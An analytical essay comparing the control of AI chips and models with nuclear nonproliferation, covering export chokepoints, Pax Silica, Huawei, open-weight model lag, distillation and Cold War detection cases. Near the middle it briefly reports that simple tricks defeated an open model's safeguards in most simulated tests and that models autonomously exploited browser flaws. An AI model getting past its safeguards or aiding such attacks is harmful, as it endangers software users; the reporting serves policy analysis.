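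Taiwan makes the chips themselves, and by most estimates TSMC produces around nine-tenths of the most advanced processors. In June 2025 Taipei put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its export control list. Its N-2 rule also keeps TSMC's newest manufacturing processes on the island. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists held after the May 2026 summit, Feifei Hung describes the rule as a way of protecting Taiwan's technological edge. She warns that Taipei has little room for manoeuvre, because Washington has been using arms sales and security commitments as leverage with Beijing. Another contributor, Aidan Powers-Riggs, thinks that President Trump cannot reduce American support without endangering America's own AI plans. Both may be right, and while Taipei depends on that support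 it is unlikely to defy Washington over a sale to a third country.

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung together supplied about four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Companies need Seoul's approval to transfer important memory technology abroad, but Washington sets the limits on selling the memory itself to China. Both companies also need American permission to bring equipment into their large factories in China, and since the start of 2026 Washington has granted it a year at a time.

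### How American rules apply abroad

The foreign direct product rule allows Washington to limit Korean memory sales. Chip factories everywhere use American equipment and design software. Under the rule, US law can treat a chip made abroad with these tools as though it came from the United States, and the maker then needs an American licence to sell it to certain buyers or destinations. A Taiwanese company may therefore need Washington's permission to sell to a customer in a third country. If it ignores the rule, it risks heavy fines and the loss of the tools it depends on.

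The United States used an expanded version of its foreign direct product rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, applied the rule to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and extended it to chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. A weaker counterpart in the nuclear trade was the American right to consent to the reprocessing of fuel the United States had supplied. That right applied to the supplied fuel, whereas the chip rule applies to foreign products made with American tools, which almost every advanced chip factory uses.

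Allies dislike the foreign direct product rule, and Washington has sometimes preferred to have them adopt their own controls. In 2022 it restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China on its own. Dutch and Japanese firms could supply some comparable equipment, so they might have taken the orders. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, and Japanese and Dutch licensing rules followed within the year. When Washington expanded the foreign direct product rule in 2024, it rewarded both countries by exempting their equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the whole policy, says that the United States pushed both countries into joining against their will and that they continued to resist some of its demands.

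The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies a deadline instead of relying on persuasion. They would have 150 days to adopt restrictions on chipmaking equipment comparable to American ones. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own. The bill also covers servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cost the company 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue.

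The Dutch government has strongly opposed the MATCH Act, a US bill on semiconductor export controls. *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as saying, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." Supporters had attached the bill to the annual defence authorisation, which made it much more likely to pass. Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma promised to try to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress passed it. He thought it went too far because it covered technology that cannot make AI chips. Dutch members of parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington might undermine the advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends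 letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of European trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites a POLITICO report. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". These governments object to losing the Chinese market and to taking orders from Washington. They were not defending a third state's right to advanced chips, and might well accept limits on other buyers if Washington sought their agreement.

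### Pax Silica

A more diplomatic form of control is Pax Silica, a grouping that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. The Netherlands joined in June. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, considers this important because of ASML. The EU also signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

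In November ten members signed a more demanding text, the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories accept a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies, promise stronger enforcement of their national rules, and propose five working groups. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the four governments whose refusal counts most, did not.

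The Pax Silica declaration does not oblige a member to refuse a sale that another member has refused, an obligation that was the London group's main achievement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers have called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, but that the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that its implementation and financing are still undecided. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but it has not shown how much of this it has spent.

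Pax Silica also does not include the rival power. Moscow took part in the London talks in 1975, while Pax Silica was formed largely out of concern about China, though the San Francisco text does not name it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an exclusive "small circle" and blockading the supply chain.

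### Denying chips to a third state

For the moment Washington can deny advanced chips to most countries without Beijing's help, and events in November 2026 showed how quickly. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring cloud providers to obtain licences showing that no restricted customer was using their chips. The rule was aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reports that within ten days Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Nobody had accused the four countries' governments of wrongdoing. Banks also withheld about $500 million in credit from one Singapore cloud company.

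That episode did not depend on the Dutch, Japanese or South Korean governments. Countries buy finished chips from American designers, which usually have them made in Taiwan. The Dutch government cannot choose who receives the chips that TSMC makes with ASML's machines. It could block servicing of the machines, but that would stop chips for everybody. The power to deny a country finished chips is therefore mostly American, though Taiwan could help or hinder.

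The four governments matter far more when a state tries to make its own chips. It needs Dutch lithography, Japanese materials, Korean or American memory and a way to match TSMC's manufacturing skill. The 94 per cent in the worked example fairly reflects how hard this is. Only China has the money and engineers to attempt all of this at once, so the future of the chokepoints depends heavily on what China sells.

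Suppose the American-led supply chain blocks a buyer 94 per cent of the time and China refuses the same buyer with probability *r*. The chance that the buyer gets no chips is then 0.94*r*. While China has no comparable chip to sell, *r* is effectively 1 and Chinese cooperation adds nothing. If China develops such a chip and sells it freely, with *r* at 0.1, the chance of blocking the buyer falls to 9 per cent. If the two powers collude and *r* is 0.9, the chance is 85 per cent. Better Chinese chips would thus remove most of America's control and give Washington its first strong reason to seek China's help in restoring it.

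### Huawei as a second supplier

China had not reached that point by late 2026, but it had started selling. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes Huawei as growing fast but unable to meet demand at home. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei raised the chip's price by 60 per cent because components were scarce. It promises a successor in 2027 and another in 2028, each with twice the computing power of its predecessor.

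Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, and DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on American chips. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking many chips together, and its clusters will soon contain up to 100,000. It has also begun using memory it designed itself, because American controls cut it off from the latest Korean and American memory chips.

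Chinese factories depend on foreign equipment too. They have no EUV machines and rely on more than 300 ASML systems of older types. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that output would suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. China therefore does not yet have a fully separate supply chain, and the Netherlands still has some influence over how quickly it develops one.

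Foreign sales are small so far. In September 2026 Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a state AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* identifies the chip as the Ascend 910C, an older model, and says Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI processors over American ones. Two months later Nvidia stopped shipping to Malaysia and other countries, which probably did not make Huawei's offer less attractive.

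Huawei is also competing for a government data centre in Egypt. The Trump administration has been preparing a rival bid, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same Bloomberg reporting. Huawei's cloud chief for Latin America told Patrick (2026) that the company might bring the chips there too (*Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Customers outside China could rent Ascend 950 computing from 30 November without buying hardware, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei advertises that the service can keep a training job running for 40 days.

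Whether this already makes China a parallel supplier depends on what the buyer wants. A tenth of DeepSeek's order, 16,000 chips, would be enough for a government that wants to run existing models on its own territory, but of little use to one that wants to overtake the American laboratories. Shortages in China also limit exports, although Beijing might accept fewer chips at home to win over a foreign government, much as both superpowers once subsidised reactors. The United States can therefore probably still keep third states from frontier AI for some years, but it is already losing the ability to keep them from useful AI, which makes any threat to cut them off less effective.

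### Rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors, lasers and chipmaking equipment. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, it began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Carmakers in several countries had to stop production lines within weeks.

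In October 2025 Beijing added five more metals to its export controls and in effect applied the American idea of a foreign direct product rule to minerals. Under the new rules, a company abroad would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Beijing also proposed to examine exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi Jinping reached an agreement in Busan, under which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended a recent expansion of its export blacklist.

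The suspension was to last until November 2026. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo noted that the May summit had failed to reaffirm the Busan pledge. He also noted that the US Trade Representative, when asked about extending the truce, replied only, "We'll see about that". Triolo thinks America cannot end its dependence quickly and painlessly, and that both governments have overused supply chains as weapons.

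China's rare-earth controls worked as a means of bargaining with Washington. They got the United States to suspend a measure it had only just introduced, which years of Chinese protest about chip controls had not done. They are much less useful for holding back third states. A country that loses its supply of magnets can still train a model on the chips it has, and China cannot easily stop chip production in Taiwan or South Korea without also hurting the factories that supply its own industry. Beijing could instead withhold rare earths from a government until it gave up something else, as Washington did with the reactor loan to South Korea in 1975. That would let China enforce a joint policy even where it sells no chips. So far, China has used rare earths only to counter American pressure, not to add to it.

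### Whether the four would hold

Control that depends on four foreign governments looks fragile, since each has its own reasons to stop cooperating and Beijing can pressure them one at a time. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. In January 2026 China barred exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces, after the Japanese prime minister spoke of helping to defend Taiwan. South Korea may be vulnerable too, since its memory-chip makers have factories in China.

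A serial chain still works fairly well when some governments give in. If two of the four governments in the worked example sold to anyone, the other two would still block the buyer 75 per cent of the time. A buyer cannot build a chip industry with Dutch machines alone. A defecting government would also have to consider the foreign direct product rule and its dependence on the United States for protection. The temptation to sell is much smaller when the buyer is not China, which accounts for a third of ASML's revenue. No other country that lacks advanced chipmaking offers ASML a market of that size.

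The calculation again assumes that the governments decide separately, but the MATCH Act could give them all the same grievance at the same time. Companies might then redesign their products without American parts to escape American law. European firms entered the enrichment market in the 1970s partly because they no longer trusted Washington as a supplier, and the United States never recovered its old position in that market.

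A state is harder to hold back if it is one of the four, such as South Korea or Japan. Washington could threaten to withhold Nvidia's processors from Seoul, but those processors contain Korean memory, which Seoul could withhold in turn. In 1975 South Korea was buying both its reactor and its fuel from abroad and had nothing comparable to withhold.

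## How far software escapes supply controls

When Nvidia halted server shipments to Indonesia in November 2026, anyone in Jakarta could still download a Chinese model about as good as the best American model available in early September. Diffusion is the spread of a technology beyond its first developers through sale, publication, theft or independent work. With AI, four things spread, and a supplier's control over each is different.

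| What spreads | How it reaches a third state | Whether a supplier can take it back | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Download or theft | No | None, since nobody can copy a bomb |
| Algorithms | Papers, code, conversation | No | Bomb physics and design |
| Skilled people | Hiring, study abroad, return home | Rarely | Centrifuge engineers |
| Ability to run models at scale | Purchase of chips and power, or rented computing | Yes if rented, no if bought | Enrichment plants |

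Controls on hardware directly limit only the ability to run models at scale, and with it the training of new ones.

### Bomb physics and the Khan network

Knowledge of the bomb also spread early. The US government published an outline of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, days after Hiroshima. Between 1964 and 1967 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. But building a bomb also required fissile material, such as enriched uranium, which stayed scarce.

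A. Q. Khan's career shows what can happen when knowledge of how to make the material spreads too. He brought centrifuge designs home to Pakistan from the Netherlands, along with knowledge of which European firms made the parts. Pakistan bought from many of those firms and was enriching uranium by the early 1980s. From 1987 Khan's network sold to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya, using middlemen in Dubai and workshops in several countries, including Malaysia. The network gave buyers a way round the suppliers' cartel, and its existence surprised many of the governments that ran the cartel.

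Even so, the Khan network's customers moved slowly. Iran bought drawings and parts in 1987 but did not announce its first low-enriched uranium from a full cascade, a linked set of centrifuges, until 2006. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and received drawings of a bomb, apparently of Chinese origin. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, when it had only a few small test cascades and no enriched uranium. Khan could sell a state the designs and many of the parts, but the state still had to build an industrial plant and keep it running reliably, which took years and gave others time to intervene.

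A downloaded model skips that stage. The weights are the finished product, and there is no ship to intercept.

### How far behind the free models are

Anyone can download open-weight models. Estimates of how far they lag behind closed models range from about two to ten months, depending on what the test covers and when the counting starts.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Raschka adds that laboratories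 may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group, has a version of its capabilities index built only from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model on that index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had been out since August, so by Raschka's way of counting it was only about four months behind at release.

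The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and by almost seven on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found the same model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", which is compatible with a lag of a few months when the leading models are improving this quickly.

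*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests may understate the lag, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Even ten months is much shorter than the nineteen years Iran took.

### What a capability costs to match

A third state that cannot download the model it wants can try to train its own. The cost of doing so falls every year, because better algorithms need less computing for the same result and newer chips do more computing per dollar. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of about three each year. If chips also give about a third more computing per dollar each year, the cost falls by a factor of roughly four.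 This estimate is rough and relies on older data, and progress may have sped up since, so the table also includes a faster case.

| Yearly fall in training cost | At first | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | $1 billion | $250 million | $63 million | $16 million |
| Tenfold | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |

A comparison of two models suggests that the faster case, in which the computing needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, is not too high. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and gives it a capability score of 142. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model released nine months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many, and scores 146. One pair of models proves little, particularly if the later one learned from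 models like the earlier one.

The table is also too optimistic for a poor state in other ways. It covers only the cost of a single successful training run, leaving out failed experiments, data and the salaries of skilled staff. Some savings also appear only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A newcomer with a small cluster would miss much of the benefit.

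The price of using a model has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this price falls about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just after a capability appears, and after two years the decline slows to less than fivefold a year.

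*The Price of Progress* (2025) collects other estimates of how fast the price of using models falls, which range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Prices reflect competition and investors' willingness to cover losses as well as technology. As the price of use falls, a third state can do more work each year with the same amount of computing and the models it already has, but this does not help it obtain a model that nobody will give it.

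### Distillation

Developers can also save money by training a model on the answers of somebody else's. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers, often with the reasoning written out. The developer then trains a second model, the student, to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distillation becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

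American companies made that complaint about Chinese ones in 2026. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Beijing rejected the accusation.

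The companies that made these charges compete with the accused and hold most of the evidence, so outsiders cannot easily check the claims. The practice also seems to have mattered more to some firms than to others. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which seems too few to explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do. Training a student model still requires a capable base model, chips and engineers who know what to ask the teacher model.

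Supply controls struggle to stop distillation because it needs no forbidden goods. The teacher model's owner sells answers, and a customer who buys a million of them looks much like a business with a million documents to process. The owner can close suspicious accounts. It can also keep its best model from the public, which would deny distillers that teacher but give up the revenue. A third state doesn't need to deceive an American company to get a teacher, because it can run an open-weight model on its own machines and collect as many answers as it likes unobserved.

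### The leading publisher

Neither superpower published centrifuge designs, and both wanted to stop leaks like Khan's. With AI, the most capable free models come from companies in China, one of the two countries that would have to enforce a joint regime. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), shown to a Harvard class in October, includes a timeline of important open-weight models. Its 2023 entries come from the American company Meta and France's Mistral, while its 2026 entries are three versions of GLM and one of Kimi, all Chinese.

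Washington controls the chips, but Beijing has more say over how soon everyone else gets a model that is nearly as good as the best. This nearly reverses the usual picture, in which Washington has the technology and asks others not to spread it. A regime that limited models could achieve very little without China's participation. While Chinese companies keep publishing models, *s*, the probability that coercion succeeds in the earlier worked example, is close to zero for a state that merely wants a good model.

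Commercial pressure makes it harder to stop people using open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an American software executive who saw a surge in their use because the flagship closed models are "too expensive". A ban would therefore also hurt American businesses.

China's help would also not be enough on its own, because American companies publish open models too. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka places it 177 days behind the closed frontier. If every Chinese company had stopped publishing before Kimi K3.1 Pro and its recent predecessors came out, third states could still have downloaded a model about six months behind the leaders instead of three. As with enrichment plants, one willing supplier is enough, so every company able to publish such a model has to refuse. According to Mozilla's *The state of open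 source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against one. An American request that Beijing stop its companies from publishing would be easier to take seriously if the United States had first agreed to stop its own.

### What chips still limit

The main objection to this argument is that weights are useless without computing power. A state that downloads a model can run only as many copies as it has chips for, and most states have few. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, countries other than the United States and China have received less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power since 2022. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that even Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the biggest American one.

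Hardware controls limit large-scale use of a downloaded model much more than small-scale use. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single working copy needs 14 chips, which fit in two standard servers. Any government and many criminals can get two servers. To run hundreds of thousands of agents that write software, analyse intelligence or carry out AI research, a state would need a large data centre and would have to keep it supplied. Hardware controls can therefore still prevent a third state from using a downloaded model to gain national power on the leaders' scale.

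Limiting the supply of chips can do little to prevent a single attack, because an attack needs so little computing power that it costs very little to run. In an offline experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with a DeepSeek model, although neither model completed the longest attack.

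The computing needed for any fixed task is also shrinking. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics chip took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models. Governments have never seriously tried to use export controls to keep such chips out of private hands, and it is hard to see how they could.

### What delay can buy

A more modest argument for denial is that it can delay the spread of the newest capabilities, even though every capability will eventually spread. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep improving. If the goal is to stay ahead, keeping others permanently behind may work as well as a ban.

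Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks by itself and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, but Epoch's Firefox results point the same way.

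The five months were clearly useful, but whether they were enough depends on how fast defenders can act on what they learn. Installing a fix on every affected machine takes longer than finding the flaw. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already concluded in June that governments could no longer restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

Delay is worth less when the danger does not depend on who is ahead. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen would remain just as dangerous after the leaders had moved on to better models, unless they had used the delay to build protection. Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. AISI notes that developers can then no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

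A joint regime might still lengthen the delay considerably. If neither great power allowed new open releases, and both stopped theft and distillation, a third state would have to train its own model. Let *C* be the cost of the leaders' model when it is new, *B* what the third state can spend, and *f* the yearly fall in cost. The third state catches up with that model after

log(*C*/*B*) / log(*f*) years.

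A third state with a budget of $50 million would wait about 2.2 years to afford a model that initially costs $1 billion if the cost fell fourfold each year, and 1.3 years if it fell tenfold. Chip controls lengthen the wait by making the state's computing more expensive. In the fourfold case, doubling its costs adds six months, and multiplying them by ten adds about 20 months. Each further month of delay requires a larger cost increase than the last, and a rich state such as the Emirates could pay the $1 billion at once if it could get the chips.

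Collusion could turn a lag of some months into perhaps two or three years, which is long enough to repair a good deal of software or stock a vaccine. The nuclear cartel often gained much more time, during which political change helped stop the spread of weapons. Libya's government decided it would rather trade with the West, and South Korea and Taiwan both got new leaders. A two-year delay would seldom outlast a government. The real delay would also probably be shorter than the formula gives, because third states would start with the models they already have, which can write code, help with research and be used to train the next ones.

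## Detecting a forbidden programme

A delay of two or three years helps the great powers only if they notice who is trying to catch up. To detect a forbidden programme, they have to find the site, learn what people are doing there, and do both early enough to act. Because they need all three, their overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If two governments have a 90 per cent chance of finding a site, an even chance of recognising its purpose and an even chance of doing so in time, their overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23 per cent.

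### The Kalahari test site, 1977

South Africa mined uranium, had not joined the NPT and was increasingly isolated because of apartheid. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* records that an American company delivered the country's first research reactor in 1965, along with highly enriched fuel. South Africa then developed its own enrichment process, and in April 1975 Prime Minister John Vorster told parliament that a pilot plant had started up. He did not mention that he had already approved work on nuclear explosives and an underground test site. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) dates that decision to 1974.

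By mid-1977 the South Africans had finished two shafts at Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert. Their plant had not yet produced enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, so they planned a trial in August with a core of depleted uranium, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. They planned a real test for 1978.

A Soviet satellite spotted South Africa's nuclear test site on 30 July 1977, and a second one made four more passes over it. On 6 August a Soviet representative delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to President Carter. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent the emergence of a new nuclear state. The Soviet Union had no relations with South Africa and could not press it directly, so it sent similar messages to Britain, France and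 West Germany, which had ties there.

The news seems to have surprised Washington. A draft reply to Brezhnev, attached to Christopher's (1977) memo *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, agreed that the two countries had a "special responsibility" to prevent new nuclear states. But it said the United States had no evidence of preparations for a test, and asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout. The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* says the Americans appear to have already had similar satellite pictures. If so, perhaps nobody had recognised what they showed.

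American satellites confirmed the report within days. On 13 August the State Department official Philip Farley judged that South Africa had probably built a nuclear test site. His memo, *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (Farley 1977), proposed that France, South Africa's main nuclear supplier, join the United States in asking to inspect the site. If South Africa refused, Washington would end all nuclear cooperation. Farley also wanted to warn Israel to stay out, and considered an emergency meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. He was in a hurry because an anti-apartheid conference would open in Lagos on 22 August, and other governments might take the matter to the UN Security Council.

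Farley did not expect South Africa to let inspectors into a real test site. He was willing to let it dismantle the site without admitting the site's purpose, if it also accepted safeguards and joined the NPT. Washington settled for less. On 19 August the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977) instructed diplomats to say that the United States would "take South Africa's word" for the time being. Washington asked South Africa to affirm that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that no test would take place. On 23 August, in *The President's News Conference*, Carter (1977) announced that South Africa had given all three assurances. South Africa covered the shafts with concrete slabs and abandoned the site.

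The affair took 17 days from Brezhnev's message to Carter's announcement. It is probably the clearest case of the superpowers dividing the work of enforcement, with Moscow supplying the intelligence and Washington and its allies applying the pressure. The Americans had their own satellites, so they did not have to trust Moscow's evidence.

Cooperation did not require much goodwill, and Moscow used the same discovery for propaganda while it cooperated. Christopher's draft included a complaint that Moscow had released a press statement alongside its private message. NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, which relays a New York Times report, quotes a White House official who was pleased that Moscow had not simply denounced South Africa and blamed Western suppliers. Yet the State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) notes that the Soviet news agency TASS was accusing the United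 States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa develop a bomb.

### What the pressure did not stop

The day before Carter's announcement, his national security adviser had sent him a summary of a much gloomier intelligence assessment. Analysts thought Vorster might delay a test, but saw no foreseeable circumstances that would end the programme (Brzezinski 1977, *Information Items*). The programme did continue for more than a decade. The enrichment plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978, and by November 1979, about 28 months after the Soviet satellite found the site, it had made enough for a device. South Africa had six bombs by the late 1980s and dismantled them only in 1990–91, when its troops had left Angola and its government was preparing to give up apartheid.

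The satellites had found the test site, the part of the programme that South Africa needed least. Its bomb used a simple gun-type design, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. The United States had dropped a bomb of that type on Hiroshima without testing it first. South Africa did need its enrichment plant, and the plant's location was well known. But outsiders did not know exactly what it was producing, and South Africa would not admit inspectors.

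*U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes how the CIA used published photographs of South Africa's enrichment plant to conclude, in November 1976, that it could enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent, far more than a power reactor needs. But analysts were still "far from certain what the South Africans are up to", according to *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, an intelligence memorandum written eight months after the Kalahari discovery. In the 1980s the US government still did not know how far South Africa's bomb programme had progressed.

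### Israel, India and Iraq

American intelligence identified Israel's reactor at Dimona in late 1960, and within a year analysts expected a bomb by 1966 or 1967. American scientists visited the site during the 1960s but never found the underground plant where Israel separated its plutonium. The forecast was good, but it gave Washington no evidence to challenge Israel's denials.

India's nuclear tests surprised the United States in both 1974 and 1998. American officials knew about the reactor and reprocessing plant behind the 1974 test but had no warning of the test itself. In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for another test, and the ambassador in Delhi showed Indian officials a photograph to persuade them to stop. They stopped, but they also learned what the satellites could detect. Before the May 1998 tests, Indian engineers worked largely at night and timed their activity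 to avoid the satellites. The CIA learned of the explosions from the Indian government's announcement.

Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, but they saw only the buildings Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large enrichment programme that used calutrons, electromagnetic machines the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. Iraq knew that intelligence analysts look for heavy electricity use as a sign of enrichment. The weapons inspector David Kay later described how Iraq had hidden the power supply of one plant, at Tarmiya, by running an underground cable from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away.

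### Governments that knew and kept quiet

A government that detects a programme may also decide not to tell anyone. By 1969 Washington had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. It saw no way to make Israel give the weapon up, and feared that public confirmation would lead Arab states to seek their own bomb or a Soviet nuclear guarantee. Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding under which Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons.

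The United States followed a similar logic with other countries. Publicity is useful when pressure can still reverse a programme, because it reassures the neighbours and brings in other governments. South Korea's programme could still be reversed, so American officials alerted its suppliers and leaked the story to the press. When a programme looks irreversible, publicity frightens the neighbours and shows everyone else that states can break the rule and get away with it. Washington kept largely quiet about India, Pakistan and pre-war Iraq. It also had little hope of stopping Brazil, but was more open about that programme because only Argentina seemed at all likely to follow.

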